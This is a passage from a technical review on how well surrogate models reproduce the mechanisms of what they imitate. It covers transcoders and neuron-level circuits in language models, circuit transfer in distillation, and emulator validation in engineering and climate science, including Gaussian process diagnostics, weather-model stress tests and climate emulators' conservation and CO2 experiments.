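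Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized a transcoder's features with neuron directions instead of random ones. The share of features whose incoming weights resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two transcoders with very different features can therefore fit the layer about equally well.

### What transcoders add to neurons

If the most faithful features are copies of neurons, researchers might do just as well by studying the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a simple replacement that keeps the most active neurons at each token and sets the rest to zero. By itself, its fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, which is worse than always outputting the layer's average. When they added a trained linear map to correct the result, the whole model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original's than with transcoders,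 but the replacement still reconstructed the layer's output considerably worse.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct makes no difference to the model's behavior. The comparison slightly favors the neurons, because they trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, which the usual transcoder loss does not include. It still shows that the two common measures of fidelity can rank the same pair of surrogates in opposite orders.

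Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at representing specific combinations of words. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron almost never did. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, while the transcoder had features more specific to red that combined two to four neurons. Such features may be easier to understand than neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents them.

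In a study of addition, features that copied neurons also had much larger effects than the other features. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that copied these neurons in three transcoders, and removing those features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing the apparent carry variable that Sutter and colleagues had found in the same model made almost no difference.

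Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the transcoders respond correctly to larger interventions, and a Jacobian describes only the response to very small changes in the input. Many of the detailed figures come from one layer of Gemma 3 4B. All 13 transcoders imitate models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters that use the whole network for every token. Many of the largest open models use only part of the network for each token, and the results for those could differ.

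### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through the model's own neurons. Neurons had looked like a poor choice in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP layer's output vector, whose entries each mix all the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, they were about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

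The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue "The parents", for example, with "are" and not "is". Arora and colleagues set every neuron outside a circuit to its average activation and calculated:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb, and "none" means that all the neurons are set to their average values. If m is 5 for the intact model, 1 for "none" and 4.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. A second test applies the same formula with the circuit's neurons set to their averages and all the others left intact. A complete circuit then scores 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests.

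Arora and colleagues use a replacement model, with the nonlinear steps held fixed, to estimate which neurons matter. But they run the final tests on the original model, so an error in the replacement can lead them to choose the wrong neurons, but it doesn't make the chosen circuit look better than it is. They also point out that *Circuit Tracing* never tested its own tracing method on ordinary neurons. It compared transcoders only with neurons whose weaker activations had been set to zero, so it is unclear how much the transcoders improved its graphs.

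They then repeated the Dallas experiment with Llama. Their method found 257 influential neurons for the question, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones Anthropic had found in Claude, including neurons for Texas and neurons that lead the model to name a capital. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed Llama's answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name the capital of another state. Changing the sixth group, for the general idea of a state, did not change the answer. In a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron was usually enough to make Llama answer with the state instead of its capital.

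This makes it less likely that the intermediate step through Texas is an artifact of cross-layer transcoders. It doesn't confirm the account of Claude, which is a different model. Arora and colleagues also knew the earlier categories when they picked the 23 neurons. Using neurons guarantees that the parts of a circuit exist in the target network, but people still have to group and label them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

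### Whether a student keeps its teacher's mechanism

Student networks are usually trained only to match their teacher's outputs, so the training does not directly favor the teacher's mechanism. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, its 6-layer student. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They looked for attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that did the same job in both models. Then they disrupted each head and measured how much the model's preference for the right number fell.

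| Job of the attention head | Fall in the teacher | Fall in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting repeated items | 28% | No such head found |
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moving them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the next number | 35% | 78% |

DistilGPT-2 carries out similar steps to its teacher, GPT-2, but depends much more on each head, apparently because it has fewer backups. It also seems to have merged the work of two of GPT-2's MLP layers into one. Someone who used DistilGPT-2 as a surrogate would get the rough order of the steps right but would greatly overestimate how much losing one head damages GPT-2.

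The teacher's outputs may explain little of the resemblance. In all three pairs in the table, the two heads have the same number within their layers (4, 11 and 1). Each layer has 12 heads in an arbitrary order, so three such matches would occur by chance only about once in 1,700 times. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026), a later study of the same two models, mentions that DistilGPT-2 began its training with copies of every other layer of GPT-2. DistilGPT-2 probably inherited these heads along with the copied weights, in which case the resemblance is not evidence that matching outputs transfers a mechanism.

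Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the models on two other tasks. The first was to name the person who receives something, in sentences where the giver's name appears twice. GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. The student tended to choose the giver, and it had no counterpart to the teacher's heads that copy the right name. A general comparison of the two models would not have revealed this, because layers at corresponding depths had an average similarity of 0.92 on ordinary stories, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures, from 0 to 1, how closely two models agree on which inputs are alike.

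In the second task, the models had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. GPT-2 gave later years a total probability of 0.855, and DistilGPT-2 gave them 0.750. The attention patterns of a head in the student's layer 4 had a correlation of 0.945 with those of an important head in the teacher's layer 9. Faumi and Sumanathilaka interpret this as the student moving the mechanism to an earlier layer. But Haskins and Adams matched the same pair of heads for finding the next number, so copied weights could explain the similarity here too. Similar attention patterns are also weak evidence of a shared function. In the task with names, some student heads had patterns that correlated with the teacher's at up to 0.78, but none of them performed the same function as the teacher's heads.

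Comparing heads by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams propose an automatic score:

alignment = average of S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

For each part of the teacher, S is its similarity to the closest part of the student. I_T and I_S are the importance of these two parts to the task, from 0 to 1. On number sequences, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.95. BERT and its student scored 0.89, although their performance was closer than that of the GPT-2 pair. Haskins and Adams conclude that similar performance is not a reliable sign of similar computation.

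Their own score has a similar weakness. It is 0.92 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on the task with names, even though DistilGPT-2, the student, cannot do that task. Most parts of a model probably matter little to any one task, so most parts of the two models match in importance even if the few that perform the task in GPT-2 have no real counterpart in the student. The average can therefore be high even when the student has lost the mechanism that a researcher wants to study.

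### Training a student to match internal parts

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tried to transfer a mechanism on purpose. The teacher was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and one of the students had 3 billion. In the main task, a text lists which objects are in which boxes, and the model has to name the contents of one box. Earlier research had identified the teacher's heads for this task. Wadhwa and colleagues disabled heads in both models one at a time and paired those whose loss had the most similar effect on accuracy. They then trained the student with the loss:

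Loss = task loss + λ × Σ (1 − CKA)

The sum is over pairs of heads, and CKA measures the similarity of their activations. The constant λ weights this similarity.

The student's accuracy was 0.72 before training and 0.78 after ordinary distillation. Matching the paired heads raised it to 0.82, close to the teacher's 0.85, while pairing the heads at random lowered it to 0.63. Wadhwa and colleagues also measured accuracy with all the heads outside the circuit disabled, and found 0.71 after ordinary distillation and 0.79 after training on the paired heads. On a second task, about what characters in a story believe, accuracy rose only from 0.63 to 0.65 with all heads active, but from 0.56 to 0.65 with the other heads disabled.

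The method therefore concentrated more of the student's ability in the chosen heads, and the random pairings show that it matters which heads researchers match. This does not yet show that the student follows the teacher's steps, because the pairing depends only on how much damage removing a head does, and two heads can do equal damage for different reasons. For example, one might find the right box while the other copies its contents. Researchers also need to know the teacher's circuit before they can use the method, so it could give them a better surrogate of a known mechanism but could not reveal an unknown one.

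## How emulators are tested in climate science and engineering

Engineers and climate scientists were building surrogates long before transcoders existed. They call them emulators and usually use them to approximate computer simulations that take hours or weeks to run. An emulator can fit every available run and then fail when conditions change, because it learned a pattern that held only in those runs. Both fields have tests meant to catch this failure.

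### Emulating a simulator with a Gaussian process

Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, treat a simulator as an unknown function because its code, though known in principle, is too complex for anyone to foresee the output. They represent the function with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to possible functions and usually favors smooth ones. At any new setting, the process gives a best estimate of the simulator's output and a standard deviation.

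Suppose an engineer simulates the temperature of a turbine blade at different speeds. Before the first run she expects about 500 °C, with a standard deviation of 20. A run at one speed then gives 530 °C. At another speed, the emulator's estimate and variance (the square of the standard deviation) are:

estimate = 500 + r × (530 − 500)

variance = 20² × (1 − r²)

Here, r is the correlation the emulator assumes between the outputs at the two speeds. It is 1 when the speeds are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If r is 0.8, the estimate is 524 °C and the standard deviation is 12 °C. With more runs, the calculation uses a table of correlations but works the same way.

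One use of emulators is calibration, which *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) defines as adjusting a simulator's unknown parameters until it fits physical observations. The paper's method also estimates the mismatch that remains with even the best parameters, so it separates the emulator's error in approximating the simulator from the simulator's error in representing the physical system.

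To check an emulator, Bastos and O'Hagan compare it with simulator runs left out of its training. The standardised error divides each miss by the emulator's own standard deviation:

e = (simulator's output − estimate) / standard deviation

If the blade reaches 560 °C in the new run, the standardised error e is 36/12 = 3. When the emulator's uncertainty is right, about 95% of standardised errors lie between −2 and 2, so a value of 3 is a warning. An emulator that is wrong by only 1 °C also fails the test if its standard deviation is 0.1 °C, because its standardised error is then 10. If all the standardised errors are close to zero, the emulator's stated uncertainty is too large.

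Errors can also look acceptable one at a time and be very improbable together. Suppose the engineer tests two similar speeds, and the emulator assumes that its errors there have a correlation ρ of 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how surprising the pair is:

D² = (e₁² + e₂² − 2ρe₁e₂) / (1 − ρ²)

For two runs, D² should average 2. If both temperatures are 18 °C above their estimates, with standard deviations of 12 °C, both standardised errors are 1.5 and D² is 2.4. If one is 18 °C above and the other 18 °C below, the errors are the same size but D² is 45. In the second case, the simulator's output changes between the two speeds far more sharply than the emulator assumed, which the average size of the errors would not reveal.

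RDocumentation, an online manual for statistical software, describes a function that uses this distance to accept or reject an emulator, and advises collecting more training data after a rejection. That advice is sensible when only the predictions matter. *Diagnostics and Simulation-Based Methods for Validating Gaussian Process Emulators* (Al-Taweel, 2018) points out that a simulator is not really a random draw from a Gaussian process, so the assumption needs checking, but the assumption is about outputs. An emulator fitted to a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n would be identical to one fitted to the formula n(n+1)/2, so both would do equally well on all of these tests.

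### Verification, validation and open systems

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which means checking whether the equations describe the real system well enough. A heat-flow program might reproduce the exact solution for a metal bar but still give wrong results for a turbine blade because its equations leave out the blade's coating.

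Official definitions of validation have differed in what a model must match. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, quote two of them. The US Department of Energy wanted to establish that a model "reflects the behavior of the real world", while the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in a real system". The first is close to requiring that the model's outputs match those of the real system, and the second is close to requiring that its mechanism match.

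Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, because natural systems are open. Someone who models groundwater has incomplete data on the rock, applies measurements from small samples to blocks many meters wide, and relies on instruments with built-in assumptions. Any of these could cause a prediction to fail. Inferring from a successful prediction that the model is true is affirming the consequent, the same fallacy that Guest and Martin found in neuroscience. A different model might fit just as well, or two errors might cancel.

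Two errors in a model can cancel. Groundwater flows at a rate equal to the conductivity of the rock times the slope of the water level. Suppose the true conductivity is 10 and the true slope is 0.02, so the flow is 0.2. A model with a conductivity of 20 and a slope of 0.01 also gives 0.2, so it would match all the data collected up to that point. If a new well then adds 0.02 to the slope, the true flow rises to 0.4, but the model predicts 0.6.

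Some hydrologists tune a model on half of their data, test it on the other half, and call the second step verification. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model almost always needs more tuning after this test, so the second half becomes training data too. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". A benchmark for surrogates can also become training data if developers keep using it to choose between designs.

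They do think that each agreement with data confirms a model to a degree, and that many varied successes make it more probable that the model's basic conception is sound. Rykiel (1996), writing about ecological models, found that some authors considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and some held that a model could only be invalidated.

A trained network is much closer to a closed system. Researchers know its weights and inputs exactly, so the part of the argument about missing data hardly applies. The problem of rival models remains, since Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations that fitted one small network. But a researcher who suspects that two errors cancel can read the relevant activations directly, whereas a hydrologist can rarely take direct measurements of rock deep underground.

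### A heat source, a lone cyclone and an unbalanced disturbance

A learned weather model is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. By 2023 the best of them rivaled conventional forecasts, but it was unclear whether they had learned how air moves or only how to match patterns.

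Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, studied this question in Pangu-Weather by giving it situations unlike its training data. They started from the average atmosphere of a season, which is smoother than the atmosphere on any real day. Because the model would drift away from this average, they subtracted the drift at every step:

new state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average] + f

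N is the model's prediction one step ahead, and f is any steady change the experimenters impose. Without a disturbance, the simulated atmosphere stays at the average indefinitely. Hakim and Masanam then disturbed one region at a time. In every experiment the effects spread outward from the source. They had expected the effects to appear all over the globe at once, since nothing in the training required signals to travel at a finite speed.

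In the first experiment, they warmed the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 °C a day. After 20 days, the nearby winds resembled the pattern theory predicts, and waves had spread into both hemispheres. In the second, they placed a single low-pressure trough over the western North Pacific in winter. Over four days, it moved east, spread into a series of waves and produced storms at the surface. The storms were much weaker in summer conditions.

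The third experiment tested the balance of forces that usually makes wind outside the tropics blow along lines of equal pressure. In this balance, the effect of the Earth's rotation offsets the push toward low pressure. Hakim and Masanam created an area of low pressure, 100 meters deep as meteorologists measure it, without changing the wind. After an hour, the low had produced an additional wind of about 5 meters per second blowing toward it. After three hours, this wind had reached 10 meters per second and was turning clockwise. After six, it was nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure, and the low had shrunk to 58 meters. The timing is plausible, since a free pendulum's direction of swing takes about nine hours to rotate a quarter turn at that latitude.

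They also added weak low-pressure systems where Atlantic hurricanes form. Only those deeper than about 5 hectopascals (roughly half a percent of normal air pressure) intensified rapidly. When they removed all the water vapor at the start, a previously intensifying storm decayed.

Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model "encodes realistic physics". The experiments are good evidence that it learned how disturbances travel and what storms need, because memorised weather maps would have been little help. However, Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies, not with a physics-based model run on the same disturbances. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) also cites later research in which Pangu-Weather and similar models had trouble with the balance between wind and pressure.

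These experiments resemble interventions between a network's layers, because the predicted state is an intermediate quantity in a long forecast. They provide evidence about how one state leads to the next, but very little about how the network computes a single step.

### Whether tiny errors grow as they should

In physics-based models of the atmosphere, tiny errors in the starting conditions grow faster the smaller they are. They begin in small, fast motions, such as those in storm clouds, and spread to larger ones. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, no matter how precise the measurements are.

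In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Pangu-Weather for this effect by running forecasts from almost identical starting points and measuring how quickly the winds diverged. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while in the learned models differences of every size grew at about the same slow rate. Both kinds of model behaved alike when the initial differences were large, so a test using only large differences would have missed the problem. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main finding, and a 2026 follow-up by Selz and Craig found the same failure in models of very different designs.

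Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the failure to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Their first clue came from training networks to predict the past. Friction and mixing make the atmosphere irreversible, so a physics-based simulation run backward breaks down quickly. But a network trained on ERA5 made useful predictions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

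To test the explanation, they used the Lorenz 96 equations, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same design and training objective, half to predict the future and half to predict the past, and varied how much of the fast behavior the data included. Networks trained on only the slow variables, recorded at long intervals, forecast well, predicted the past usefully but less accurately, and did not reproduce the butterfly effect. In networks trained on complete data, small errors grew rapidly and backward predictions diverged, as they do with the equations. These networks' forecasts of the slow variables were also about seven times worse.

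Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its separately trained versions step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacks the butterfly effect. The 1-hour version, run continuously, makes useful forecasts for only 2.0 days, but small errors grow in it in a way much closer to their growth in physics-based models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this is the real butterfly effect. Physics-based experiments lead them to expect the fastest early growth where rain is falling, but it isn't always there, and the 1-hour version produces small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains.

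Picking the version with the best forecasts would therefore mean picking the one least like the atmosphere in this respect. Ameisen and colleagues found a milder case in language models, where the transcoders with the best fit responded slightly less accurately to interventions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that a learned model is not wrong just because it disagrees with a physics-based one, since it may forecast the weather in a different way.

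*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts with a physics-based system, using 50 forecasts from each model, all starting on the same day in June 2021. In AIFS-ENS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, small-scale differences between forecasts were already at their maximum in the first output, so the test couldn't show whether they would have grown properly. In NeuralGCM-ENS, the differences started more than ten times too small and stayed too small.

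They also measured the energy of the winds at each scale, from continental down to a few hundred kilometers. In the atmosphere, energy passes on balance from smaller motions to larger ones. The first three models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not reproduce this transfer. NeuralGCM-ENS, which includes a conventional physics solver, reproduced the transfer but had too little energy at the smaller scales. Checking only the amounts would have favored the three models that move energy incorrectly. All the results come from a single starting date, so the details may differ in other weather.

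### Conservation of energy and water

Energy cannot appear from nowhere, so a learned climate model that warms the air faster than energy enters it must be wrong. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, made this check on ACE, a family of emulators from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2). The versions they studied imitate a physics-based model called SHiELD. In watts per square meter, SHiELD's energy budget is approximately:

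change in the atmosphere's energy = net energy entering + 1.13

The extra 1.13 is heating that SHiELD itself does not account for. An exact zero would therefore be the wrong standard for its emulator.

An earlier version, ACE2-SOM, violated this budget when researchers abruptly quadrupled the carbon dioxide. One remedy is a corrector, which changes the temperature by the same amount everywhere after each six-hour step so that the budget balances. For example, if the net energy entering is 2 and the predicted atmosphere has gained 5 when the permitted gain is 3.13, the corrector removes the excess 1.87 by cooling the air by about 0.004 °C.

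A model with a corrector passes the conservation check whatever else it gets wrong. In models trained on the older kinds of data, the corrector slowed the false response without fixing it, because a budget can balance even when the individual energy flows are inaccurate. A similar corrector for water caused a new error. After the quadrupling, rainfall in ACE2-SOM fell by almost 1 millimeter a day, roughly ten times the expected drop. The model had predicted a surge of water vapor, and the corrector cut the rain to balance the water budget.

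Conservation is better evidence when it is not enforced. Clark and colleagues later trained a version on more varied data without the energy corrector, and it still approximately conserved energy. Its predicted temperatures and energy flows were therefore consistent with each other, which training on separate variables does not guarantee.

### Warmer seas and more carbon dioxide

Climate models have to predict conditions that nobody has observed. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models from six groups to see how well they do this. Each model simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 using observed sea temperatures. Most came closer to ERA5 than a conventional model did, though they had the advantage of being trained on it. They also did similarly well at reproducing the effects of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

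The groups then repeated the simulation with the sea 2 or 4 °C warmer everywhere. Physics-based models predict that the land will warm more than the sea. DLESyM and the high-resolution version of NeuralGCM roughly reproduced this pattern. Two versions of ArchesWeather produced warming everywhere, but no extra warming over land. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 simulated too little ocean warming and a cooling of the land, which is physically implausible. The historical scores had given little indication of these large differences.

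*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, calls good historical performance "necessary but insufficient". *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports that a newer ACE model reduced the error in the pattern of El Niño rainfall from 0.47 to 0.44 millimeters a day per degree of warming. That is a real gain under the conditions tested, but it does not show how the model would behave if the seas were 4 °C warmer.

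Henn and colleagues excluded carbon dioxide from the models' inputs. Its concentration rises steadily, so a network can infer the date from it and learn when particular El Niños occurred. Such a network would reproduce the past accurately without having learned what causes an El Niño's effects.

Clark and colleagues found a related shortcut in ACE. In its training data, sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together, so the model could not learn their separate effects. Three tests that separate the two causes exposed the problem:

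| Test | SHiELD | Earlier ACE models | Retrained ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed sea temperatures, carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level | Air near the surface still warms with the sea | Only about 0.3 °C of warming from 1980 to 2020 | Accurate |
| Seas 4 °C warmer, carbon dioxide unchanged | Land and sea both warm | Land cools, and air over the sea warms only slightly | Typical error of 0.22 °C |
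| Carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled | Lower atmosphere warms gradually | Lower atmosphere reaches its final state in about 90 days | Close match |

To retrain the model, Clark and colleagues ran nine five-year simulations with SHiELD. The seas warmed by 1 °C a year, while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. These runs supplied a third of the new training data. Models trained on the same total amount of data without them did worse, so varying sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately evidently helped. The retrained model also reproduced a change in reflected sunlight that comes mainly from a decrease in clouds, although it doesn't represent clouds explicitly.

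Passing these tests is good evidence that the retrained model distinguishes the effects of sea temperature from those of carbon dioxide. It is weaker evidence that the model would handle other new conditions, because its training now includes warm seas at ordinary levels of carbon dioxide, which makes the test with seas 4 °C warmer less unfamiliar than it was for the earlier models. The retrained model also failed in a way that none of the three tests had revealed. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the water in the upper atmosphere dropped almost to zero in year 506, and the world then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years.

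NeuralGCM has an advantage in such tests because its physics solver already computes large-scale air movements. Chen, Leung and colleagues tested it on 526 winter cyclones, on strong El Niños and with seas up to 4 °C warmer. In the warming tests, its global average temperature and rainfall changed much as they do in physics-based models, but its upper atmosphere responded differently. Some of NeuralGCM's success comes from equations that its designers wrote, so it is hard to tell how much the learned part contributed. Similarly, a replacement model matches its target partly because researchers copied the attention layers.

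### Opening a weather model

Learned weather models are neural networks, so researchers can alter their internals as well as their inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet used such methods extensively on these models. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on Google DeepMind's GraphCast and found features that correspond to tropical cyclones, heavy rain and the time of day.

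In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) altered such features and observed the effect on forecasts. One feature corresponded to no recognizable weather pattern. When they rotated all the weather around the globe, it stayed active at the same points of GraphCast's internal grid. Removing it increased the error in a standard global pressure measure by 19% after two days, while removing another feature of similar extent had almost no effect. GraphCast therefore depends on something that has no counterpart in the atmosphere, and an explanation that listed only weather features would leave out an important part. This dependence doesn't mean that GraphCast's physics is wrong, since conventional simulations also calculate on grids.

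Gu and Last also tested whether features with a physical meaning affect forecasts as their labels suggest. GraphCast tends to underestimate how quickly tropical cyclones strengthen. In forecasts of seven storms, returning a feature associated with rising air to its usual level on storm-free days reduced the forecast strengthening by a median of 2.5 hectopascals. The median reduction was 3.0 hectopascals for a feature associated with rotating wind. Comparable features with no link to storms had an effect of less than 0.1 hectopascals. GraphCast's forecasts of strengthening therefore evidently depend in part on the two features.

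Amplifying the rising-air feature reduced the error in storm intensity by a median of 51%, but only when Gu and Last chose the best strength for each storm in hindsight. When they chose the strength using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the unaltered forecast's 6.4. A simple statistical correction that does not use the network's internals reduced the error to 2.3. Improving the forecast is therefore a poor test of whether a feature has the right label. Gu and Last say that their labels record statistical associations and do not establish that a feature represents a physical process.

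### Which tests carry over to neural networks

Weather researchers can check an artificial experiment against physical laws, because they know which way the wind should turn and that energy must balance. No comparable laws predict what a layer of a language model should do with an altered activation, but researchers can make the same alteration in the original network and observe the effect. Hakim and Masanam could not do this with the real atmosphere, since nobody can set it to its seasonal average and then disturb one part of it.

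The test that varied sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately applies most directly to transcoders. A researcher can find two activations that rise and fall together on ordinary text, change one without the other, and compare the transcoder's response with the original layer's. Training on such cases might improve the transcoder, as it improved ACE, but the researcher would then need different cases to test it.

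Researchers could also run a similar test of error growth on a neural network by disturbing an early layer by several different amounts and comparing how the disturbances grow through the network and through its replacement model. Matching Jacobians shows only that the two respond alike to very small disturbances. The learned weather models behaved normally after large disturbances and abnormally after tiny ones, so a comparison at a single size could miss a difference in mechanism.

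Standardised errors would require a surrogate that estimates its own uncertainty, which a Gaussian process does and an ordinary transcoder does not. If an emulator's uncertainty grows far from its training runs, users can at least see where to trust it less. Conservation checks are the least useful, because nobody knows of a general quantity that a language model must conserve. Some exact rules, such as a token's attention weights adding up to 1, hold by design in both the network and a replacement model that copies its attention, so checking them would be as uninformative as checking the energy budget of a model with a corrector.

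Researchers have sometimes made limited claims about mechanism after an emulator passed these tests. Hakim and Masanam claim that Pangu-Weather encodes realistic physics, referring to how winds, pressure and moisture affect one another over time. Clark and colleagues write that experiments like theirs can demonstrate that models get "the right answers for the right reasons", which in their case are the separate effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide. Neither group claims that its network carries out the same calculations as a physics-based simulator within each step. Clark and colleagues could investigate that further because they have both SHiELD's code and ACE's weights, but their tests compare only the two models' predictions.
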